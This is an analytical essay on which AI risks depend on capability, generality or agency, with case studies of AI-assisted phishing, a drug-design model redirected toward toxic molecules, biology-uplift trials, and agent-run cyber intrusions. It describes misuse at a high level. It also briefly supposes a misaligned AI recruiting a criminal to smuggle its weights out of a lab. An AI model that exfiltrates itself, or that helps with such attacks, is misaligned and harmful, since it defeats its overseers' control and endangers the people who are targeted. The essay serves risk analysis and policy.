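# Which AI risks depend on capability, which on generality and which on agency

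## Capability, generality and agency, and how to test which one a risk needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in capability (how well they do a task), generality (how many tasks they can do) and agency (how far they pursue goals without a person directing them). Much of the debate over AI safety is about these properties, because people often propose to make AI safer by limiting one of them. They suggest building narrow tools instead of general ones, capping how powerful a system may become, or building systems that answer questions but don't pursue goals. Each proposal protects only against the risks that depend on the property it limits. Which risks depend on which property is therefore a practical question, and it is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people use the terms loosely.

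### Three properties that come apart

Capability is how well a system performs a given task. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it performs competently, and a system with little generality is called narrow. Agency combines goal-directedness and autonomy in a system that can act. All three come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of the others.

A good Go program plays better than any living person, but it can do nothing else, and any agency it has is limited to the game. A small chatbot, the kind that runs on a phone, can produce a recipe, a translation, a birthday poem and an answer about tax. Most of this is passable and little of it is good, and the chatbot does nothing until somebody types. An auction-bidding bot needs only a few dozen rules, and a patient human bidder would probably do better. Once its owner sets a maximum price, the bot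 monitors listings for the next fortnight, bids in the closing seconds, raises the bid when a rival tops it, and moves on to another seller when it loses. Unlike the Go program and the chatbot, it spends real money in pursuit of an outcome with nobody watching.

People often use "capability" to cover generality and agency too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, which combines generality with capability in the narrower sense. Its list of capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control also includes "agentic capabilities", so the word covers agency as well. This usually does no harm, but it causes confusion when somebody claims that a risk comes from capability, because the claim could be about any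 of the three.

"Agent" is less clearly defined. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no widely accepted definition. They note that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks for a user, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

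Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. It depends on how much control the system has and how consequential the environment is, so control over a simulated world earns a lower grade than the same control over a physical one. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to breaking a hard goal into many subgoals and, at the highest grade, generating new ones. Generality is the range of roles and tasks a system can handle. They graded AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program), ChatGPT-3.5 (a 2022 chatbot without tools), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model, given tools such as browser control) and Waymo's driverless car.

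| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four but is narrower than a plain chatbot, which is decent evidence that agency and generality can vary independently. The table has no column for capability in the sense of skill at a task. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but gets the lowest efficacy score because it can only affect a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count generality as part of agency. The auction bot is a reason to keep them separate, because it does only one thing but acts on its own for weeks.

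### The parts of agency

"Agency" covers goal-directedness, autonomy and affordances, which a designer can remove one at a time. Goal-directedness means choosing outputs or actions because they bring about a particular outcome, and adjusting when obstacles arise. Autonomy is how long and how far a system acts without a person deciding the next step. Both have little effect without affordances, which are the actions open to the system, such as sending messages, running code or moving a vehicle.

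Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The two might run identical software with the same aim of raising returns, and differ only in their affordances, because the second has a brokerage account. If the second adviser had to wait for its owner's approval before every order, its aim and affordances would stay the same, but its autonomy would drop almost to nothing. A standing order that buys $200 of an index fund on the first of each month could run for thirty years without anyone touching it, and it has access to real money. But it doesn't adjust its actions to reach any outcome, and would keep buying even if the fund lost half its value.

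A regulator who asks for trading software "without agency" could mean several different restrictions, and they protect against different things. Requiring a person to approve each order stops a program from trading out of control overnight. It does much less against a persuasive program whose owner approves every order.

Other recent work makes similar distinctions. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space (the tools, permissions and systems within its reach) separately from its autonomy, which is low when the agent often pauses for approval. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a finer distinction between affordances and permissions. If a system needs an affordance to do its job, the people deploying it can still limit what it is permitted to do with that affordance. For example, a mail assistant could have access to the mailbox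 but be permitted only to draft messages, not send them.

### Four kinds of risk

Risks also differ in how the harm comes about. Most of what people worry about falls into four kinds: misuse, accident, misaligned goals and structural risk. These correspond closely to the categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's approach.

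Misuse is deliberate harm by a person using an AI system as a tool. In an accident, the system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, without detecting that the harm will follow. Shah and colleagues, who call these mistakes, give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system works towards something its developers did not want. Shah and colleagues ask whether it *knowingly* goes against the developers' intent, and they define "knowingly" very broadly. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes institutions, markets and incentives. No single person or system is at fault, so correcting one person or one model would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues warn that these kinds of risk overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned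 system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the lab, which is both misuse and misalignment.

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by mechanism of harm into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is sensible for a report to governments, but it does not show which property a risk needs. Malfunctions, for example, include both a chatbot's false answer and a scenario in which AI systems end up outside anyone's control. The false answer needs no agency, while loss of control, they say, needs advanced capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity.

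*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies them by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after deployment. It also classifies them by the domain of the harm. One of the seven domains covers the safety and limitations of AI systems themselves, and includes categories for dangerous capabilities and for a lack of capability. But neither classification records whether each risk needs capability, generality or agency.

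### Requiring, growing with, spreading with

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), says in brief that rising capabilities are a concern because more capable systems create larger-scale risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects this as a general rule. It points out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that organisational failures may be due more to deployment decisions and incentives than to anything inside the system. "More of this property, more risk" can stand for several different claims, and separating them resolves much of this disagreement.

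In voice-cloning fraud, a criminal phones someone in the voice of a relative and asks for money. The fraud *requires* some capability, because a clone that sounds like a robot fools nobody. Above that minimum it *grows with* capability, since a better clone fools more people. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, listeners took AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Generality can make the fraud more common through *wider use*, without making any single call more convincing. Suppose that millions of people install a general assistant because it does so many useful things, and that copying voices is one of them. More people then have a tool they could use for the fraud.

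These claims call for different remedies. If a risk requires a property, a low enough cap on that property eliminates the risk. If the risk only grows with the property, a cap reduces the risk without eliminating it, and whether the cap is worthwhile depends on its drawbacks. If the property matters only because it leads to wider use, a narrow system used as widely would do the same damage, and limiting distribution would help without a cap.

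The EU's AI Act partly separates a model's reach from its capabilities and autonomy. Recital 110 says that the systemic risks of general-purpose models increase with the models' capabilities and reach, and that autonomy and access to tools are among the factors that influence these risks. Recital 111 lists the number of users as a separate criterion, alongside autonomy, scalability and access to tools. A report on measuring reach by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines it as the number of people who directly interact with a model. The report notes that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, become relevant when many people use the model, regardless of how its capabilities compare with the frontier. Deployment breadth is a wider concept that covers how many people, firms and decisions rely on the same system. It is not a form of capability, generality or agency,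 though each of them can increase it.

Proposals for safer AI rely most on the strongest of these claims, that a danger requires a property. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, each hold that the gravest danger needs three properties at once. Increasing a property can also reduce a risk. The first way Shah and colleagues list to reduce mistakes by AI systems is to improve the systems' capabilities.

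### The removal test

One way to find out which claim is true of a given harm is to take a property away and ask whether the harm would still occur. Lawyers do something similar when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The AI version, called the removal test here, has four steps.

1. Describe the harm in terms that somebody could count: who loses what, and how often.
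2. Lower one property to a stated level and hold the rest fixed.
3. Let the people involved respond. A criminal whose tool gets worse will look for a way round, and so will a busy employer.
4. Compare the harm with what it was before.

If the harm is gone, it required the property. If it is smaller, it grew with the property, and if it is unchanged, it did not depend on the property. The harm may also disappear for a while and then return because someone or something supplies what the model now lacks. A person can do the planning that the model no longer does. So can scaffolding, which is ordinary software that feeds a model goals and observations and carries out its outputs as actions. The third step is there to catch these displaced harms, since a test on the model alone would record them as gone.

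In written scenarios, it is fairly easy to change one property of an AI and hold the rest fixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used such scenarios to study how people assign causal responsibility to AI. It varied the AI's autonomy between scenarios and kept the AI's efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same, so those other properties could not have caused a shift in the participants' judgements.

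### A spam generator, one property at a time

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI has contributed to the recent rise in phishing. A fraudster could connect a general-purpose language model to a mailing program and a stolen list of addresses. The model writes a message tailored to each person, the program sends it, and the model handles the replies until the victim pays or stops replying. If 100,000 messages go out each week and one in 1,000 ends in a payment (both figures are invented), there are 100 victims a week.

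The first test is to lower capability by replacing the model with one that writes clumsily. Fluency matters to this fraud because it helps the messages pass as human. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had chatted for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took its text for a human's 77% of the time. With a clumsy model the success rate falls, but not to zero, since crude spam made money long before language models existed. At one payment per 10,000 messages, 100,000 messages produce 10 victims. The fraudster can recover some of the loss by paying a fluent human to write a template, though the messages are then no longer tailored. Lowering capability therefore reduces the harm, and part of what remains depends on a human writer instead of the model.

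If we restore the good writing and remove generality, the model can write phishing emails in English and do nothing else. If everyone on the list speaks English, there are still 100 victims, and the harm is unchanged. Generality may well explain how the fraudster got a model that writes so well, since a firm built the general model for other customers and he just signed up. But that is the claim about wider use, which is separate from what the fraud needs to work.

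The next test removes the model's goal-directedness, so it writes whatever text the latest prompt requests and does not track whether the victim pays. The fraudster still wants the money, so he sets up the mailing program to request an opening message, then a reminder, then an answer to the victim's doubts, and the count climbs back towards 100. The harm is displaced, because he and the scaffolding now supply the goal-directedness. Removing the model's affordances has the same result, because existing bulk-mailing software can send the messages if the model cannot.

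The effect of reducing autonomy depends on whether only the model or the whole system becomes less autonomous. If only the model stops after each message, the mailing program calls it again a moment later and the number of victims stays the same. If a person must read and release every message, one fraudster might get through 5,000 a week, which at the original success rate means 5 victims. The harm is much smaller, and the reduction is greater than the one from cutting capability. It works because the limit applies to the model, program and human together, so a developer cannot impose it by changing only the model.

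### When the order of removal matters

The test's main weakness is that the properties interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others have already been removed. In the full spam operation, removing capability by cutting the success rate tenfold reduces the number of victims from 100 a week to 10, a difference of 90. If autonomy is removed first, only 5 victims a week remain, and the same cut reduces them to 0.5, a difference of 4.5. The model's capability could therefore account for 90 victims a week or for 4.5, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either figure.

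The verdict can also change depending on what has already been removed. Suppose the fraudster's costs make him give up if he gets fewer than three victims a week. Removing only capability from the full system leaves him 10 victims, and removing only autonomy leaves him 5. He continues in both cases, so both removals count as "smaller". But if autonomy has already been removed, removing capability makes him give up, so that removal counts as "gone".

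It is also sometimes impossible to change one property and hold the rest fixed. If a task has twenty steps and every step must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such tasks alone. At 90% per step, it finishes about 12%. Lowering a system's capability therefore also lowers the autonomy that anyone could usefully give it, even if its permissions stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a definition of generality, from Morris and colleagues, as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. On that definition, a system that gets worse at everything also becomes narrower, because its weaker skills drop below the target. Affordances in turn affect capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that how close a system comes to the ceiling of its abilities depends partly on its affordances, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel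 likewise observe that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and tools.

The test is still useful, but its results can't be read as fixed shares of blame. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly decline to multiply capability, autonomy and access into one universal risk equation, because doing so would hide the differences between mechanisms. It makes sense to run the removals in more than one order and to state with each verdict what else was in place. For example, the verdict that spam requires a capable model holds only where something has already forced the fraudster to read his own mail.

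## A drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules: misuse of a narrow tool

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, to talk about how somebody might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, and its staff had never considered the question. To find out, they set MegaSyn, their commercial molecule generator, to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Ekins and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that the software listed 40,000 candidates that met their threshold in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known weapons.

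The team made none of the molecules, so the experiment gives no evidence that the new ones are actually poisonous. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, it demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a tool built for therapy and how much the redirected search turns up. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program.

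### How a generator and a scoring model work together

Software of this kind has two main parts, a generator and a scoring model. The generator has learned from a large collection of known molecules what a plausible molecule looks like, and it proposes new ones. Without guidance, most of its proposals would be useless. The scoring model predicts how each candidate would behave in the body, including whether it would act on the intended target and how toxic it would be. The generator then proposes more molecules like the high-scoring ones, and over many rounds its proposals shift towards whatever properties raise the score.

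The software normally adds points for a candidate molecule's predicted benefit and subtracts points for its predicted toxicity. Urbina and his colleagues made it add points for toxicity instead. The software needed no new information about poisons, because a scoring model that can be used to avoid toxic molecules already predicts which molecules are toxic. Urbina told Scientific American that the work was no different from what the company had done before.

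### Taking the properties away

Nobody was hurt, so a reasonable measure for the removal test is the number of plausible toxic candidates a malicious user would have after one night's work.

The software had very little agency. It was goal-directed in a weak sense because it searched for high scores, but a person decided what the score rewarded, and the software could only add molecules to a list. Without the search, the generator would propose molecules without using the scores, and the scoring model would rank them afterwards. The user would still get a list, though it would be worse and take longer to produce. Any intent to do harm would have come from the user, just as it would come from the people involved if a small group used obedient AI to seize power.

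MegaSyn also had hardly any generality to remove, since it only designed molecules. Narrowing it further, to a single group of diseases, might have made no difference. The company had previously used the software to look for molecules that could help with conditions such as Alzheimer's, and those molecules act on the same target in the body as one of the known weapons.

Lowering the model's capability would reduce the risk, at least in theory. If the scoring model could not tell a poison from a harmless molecule, the list might be just as long, but hardly anything on it would be useful to someone looking for poisons. Unfortunately, drug companies need the same ability, since a company that can't predict toxicity will waste years on drugs that harm people. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* concerns a more targeted remedy, in which researchers hold back the sensitive chemical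 data instead of weakening the whole model.

If one company weakened its product, a user could also switch to another tool, so the misuse would move unless the alternatives became weaker too. Urbina and colleagues trained their software on molecules from a public database, and they note that the underlying generator resembles open-source programs that anyone can get.

The remaining safeguard is to restrict access, which is not one of the three properties. The team proposed waiting lists, so that a company could check users' credentials before giving them sensitive models or data. They also proposed letting outsiders use a model only through an interface that its owner controls, which could cap the number of molecules per user and return only those with low predicted toxicity. These measures would stop a casual misuser but would not affect software that people have already downloaded. Generating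 the toxic molecules took one ordinary computer a few hours, so a rule that applies only to very large computations would not cover it.

### Whether design is the hard part

To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, and deliver it to the victims. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it could readily lead to weapons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing new ones.

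An example with invented numbers shows why this objection has force. Suppose a would-be poisoner has a 90% chance of settling on a usable design, since he can pick a known poison, a 2% chance of making it and a 10% chance of delivering it. His overall chance of success is 0.18%. A perfect design tool would raise that only to 0.2%, while a tool that doubled his chance of making the substance would raise it to 0.36%.

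The main exception is when a defence looks for known threats, because a new design might get past it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes work in which open-source protein-design models produced variants of proteins of concern that existing screening tools missed. The researchers and four DNA-synthesis companies then patched the screening to catch more of them.

Biological design tools have also improved a good deal since 2022. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone has to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5%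 of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the top tools were both. Another survey found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools.

The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on who has the designs. A trained biologist with a laboratory can test fifty designs and throw away the failures, so better designs could matter a lot to them. Someone with no laboratory experience can't do anything with the designs, however good they are. To make that person dangerous, AI has to help with the laboratory work, and researchers have now tested whether it does.

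### How researchers measure misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is the extra ability to do deliberate harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the tools already available. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" alone most commonly means any change in human capability or performance due to AI access, including a beneficial one. To measure misuse uplift, researchers typically divide people at random into a group with the AI system and a group with only the internet, give both the same task and compare the results. Having volunteers build real weapons could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that need similar skills.

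How much risk a new model seems to add depends on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a dangerous piece of laboratory work. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The developer compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible way to measure what releasing Beam would add, but small additions accumulate. If five releases in a row each made novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, every developer could truthfully report a modest effect, and novices would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as when they started.

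### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

By early 2025, chatbots were scoring better than specialists on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a member of the team behind the largest laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to succeed at laboratory work.

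In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a fully equipped lab for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The participants worked alone, without instructions or teachers, on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

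This is some evidence against large uplift, but it is weaker than the main result suggests. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

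Earlier laboratory trials were far too small to settle whether AI provides uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies including one with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten, in which the AI group seemed to do better.

Chatbots help novices much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based problems. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. The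 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. This fits well with the laboratory trial, where participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. If tacit knowledge explains the whole gap, better chatbots will not help novices much, and the bottleneck objection still holds.

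Lack of hands-on skill probably doesn't explain all of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with a purely computational step, choosing the right components and method. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used both the right components and a method that would have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had failed before hands-on skill mattered, and the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how often novices in general would succeed with the right components and method, since those who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. Still, if wrong answers caused much of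 the failure, this uplift grows with capability, and a trial of 2025 models is rather weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

How long the manual skills take to learn is also disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say they think a beginner can learn routine techniques in weeks, but that the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that people who treat inexperience as a safeguard fail to distinguish the two. The trial supports them on cell culture, which more than half of the internet-only group managed without a teacher. It supports them less on the sequence as a whole, which about 94% of participants failed to complete in eight weeks.

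The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in their cell-culture task and did not find it. Their trial was larger, and the institute gives no success rates for its laboratory studies, so the trial should carry more weight for now.

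### More dangerous experts, or more people who are dangerous

Specialised tools and general chatbots seem to raise the risk in different ways. A molecule generator or protein-design model mostly helps people who can already make and test what it proposes, so it may extend what experts can do. A chatbot explains things to anyone who asks, at whatever level they need, so it may increase the number of people who can do what experts can already do.

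Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people have the skills for some attack, that one person in 100,000 would want to carry it out, and that skill and malice are unrelated. On average, 0.1 people would have both the skills and the desire. If chatbots spread the skills to a million people, that number rises to 10. A specialised tool that only the original 10,000 can use leaves it at 0.1 but might make the attack far worse. Checking credentials could plausibly limit misuse of a specialised tool with a few thousand users, but it is hopeless for a chatbot that is to remain a product for everyone.

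The evidence is consistent with this contrast but does not establish it. Hong and colleagues recruited only novices, so their trial did not measure what experts gain, and the novices' own gain in the laboratory was modest at most. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether harmful capabilities mainly help experts or novices. Even a large uplift in laboratory skill need not increase harm proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That seems reasonable, because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several and novices are not the only people who might cause an outbreak.

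The two routes may also merge. General-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for a user who types requests in plain language, so a tool's narrowness no longer keeps beginners from using it. Nobody has measured well how much difference this makes. Agents could eventually take over some of the manual work too, much as they have begun to do for attackers in computer intrusions. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. But the person requesting an experiment needs less skill than before, because the laboratory supplies it. Agency, which was irrelevant to the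 drug-design case, could matter a great deal when agents run the tools and the equipment.

### When narrowness does help

If the chatbots in the laboratory trial had been restricted to biology, the novices would have lost very little, since they were asking about biology. A chatbot that could discuss anything except biology would be almost as general as an unrestricted one, but nearly useless to them. For this kind of misuse, whether a system has the dangerous ability matters much more than how wide its range of abilities is.

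Some developers try to create such a gap by leaving data about pathogens out of a model's training. Bengio and colleagues caution that many such safeguards have had little thorough testing, and that users can remove them from models whose weights are public. But a very general model that does have this gap is safer in this respect than a drug-design program that does only one thing.

Restricting an AI tool to one domain protects against misuse when that domain is harmless. A program that plays Go or predicts bus arrivals is no help to a poisoner, however well it works. The risk is greater when a tool needs information about how to hurt people to do its job well. A drug-design model has to predict which molecules are toxic, and it would still need to do so if it were made narrower.

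## Cyberattacks run by AI agents: autonomy in place of human labour

Someone who gets a list of toxic molecules from a program still has to do the laboratory work, but almost all the work of breaking into computer networks happens on a computer, where an AI agent can do it. Large intrusion campaigns used to need teams of skilled people, and their cost limited how many organisations an attacker could target. Attackers now hand much of the work to agents, so these attacks are useful for studying what autonomy adds to misuse.

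### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the operation rather than the decisions about its direction.

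People chose the targets and started each campaign. Scaffolding then split the job into small technical tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude, stored the results and moved the operation to its next stage. The agents surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, sorted stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service and wrote up what they had done. They kept track of their progress across sessions lasting several days, so nobody had to reconstruct the work after a break.

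The operators stepped back in at a few points to decide whether to move from surveying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further in, and which data to take and keep. They chose the overall aim, and Claude pursued the smaller aims that the scaffolding gave it.

The group's technology was fairly ordinary. It mostly used open-source tools that professional security testers use, and its own code mainly connected those tools to the model. The difference was that the model did work that people would otherwise have done.

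### How much one operator can cover

Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of the total effort. At that share, each operator gets through five to ten times as much work as they could alone, because the multiplier is 1/*h* when people do a fraction *h* of the work.

The same report gives times for two stages of the operation, which imply a larger multiplier. The ratios below compare the shortest time with the shortest and the longest with the longest.

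| Stage | AI working time | Human working time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 24 to 30 |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 18 to 24 |

The high ends of the two ranges may not go together. Four hours of AI work against two minutes of human work would be a ratio of 120 to 1, while one hour against ten minutes would be only 6 to 1. But most plausible pairings are well above the factor of 5 to 10 that the overall estimate implies.

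The difference is partly because the table covers only two stages, while the overall estimate covers a whole campaign, in which people also had to pick the targets, set up the scaffolding and decide what to do with the stolen material. At the upper end of both ranges, the two stages take ten hours of AI time and half an hour of human time, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the other work took the operator one more hour per target (an invented figure), people would do 1.5 of the 11.5 hours, or 13%, which is within Anthropic's range.

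An hour of AI work might also replace much more or much less than an hour of human labour. At its busiest the campaign made several requests per second, so an hour might replace a day of typing and reading by a person. But the AI might also spend that hour on a dead end that an expert would have abandoned in five minutes. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and it could see only what happened on Claude. The true human share could be larger if the operators did work elsewhere, such as reading the stolen files.

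Whichever figure is right, the human steps limit how many targets can be attacked. An operator who spends an hour and a half on each target can handle about 26 in a 40-hour week, provided the agents work on many targets at once. If the agents became ten times as fast, each intrusion would finish sooner, but the operator would still handle about 26 a week. In a team where each person has one job, the slowest job limits the whole team. For example, if one person approves every data theft and each approval takes 20 minutes, the team can complete at most three targets an hour, and adding people at earlier steps would only lengthen the approver's queue.

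Attackers therefore gain most from removing the last few human steps. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10, and going from 90% to 99% raises it to 100. At 100% the formula sets no upper limit, so attacks are limited by something other than labour, such as the price of computing, the supply of vulnerable targets or the speed at which defenders react.

### From a few gates to none

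A year later, at least one group of attackers had removed the human checkpoints. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that Google's analysts call exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system looks for flaws revealed by new security patches, writes code to exploit them and runs it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google found victims' data on the attackers' server. Riley (2026) points out in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the company had said only two months earlier that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

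Someone still assembled the system and supplied the access keys for its language models, and the data on the server suggest that its operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But a person now makes these decisions once, for any number of victims, instead of approving each break-in.

That autumn, another attacker worked in much the same way. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker had nothing more to do after launching the agents. The AI models cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per successful breach. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) adds that a security researcher watched the break-ins as they happened.

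Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some attackers downloaded public frameworks that provide much of the same scaffolding. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of a theft that reached more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. But people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

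### What the count of incidents can show

The longest public list of such attacks is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them (68%), ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67 (23%) and ran it on its own in 25 (9%). Semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks made up none of the 27 incidents in 2024, 13 of 80 (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026.

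The list also qualifies Google's claim of a "first", because at least 24 other entries have the same top grade for autonomy. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee described the case more narrowly in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), as the first example her group had identified of an attacker automating the whole process from finding a flaw to breaking in.

The entries come from published reports, so the list omits attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up. Miessler (2026), who built the list in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says it has certainly missed some incidents and got others wrong. Miessler grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as merely suspected, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Much of the rise from 27 incidents to 177 could easily be due to companies looking harder and publishing more.

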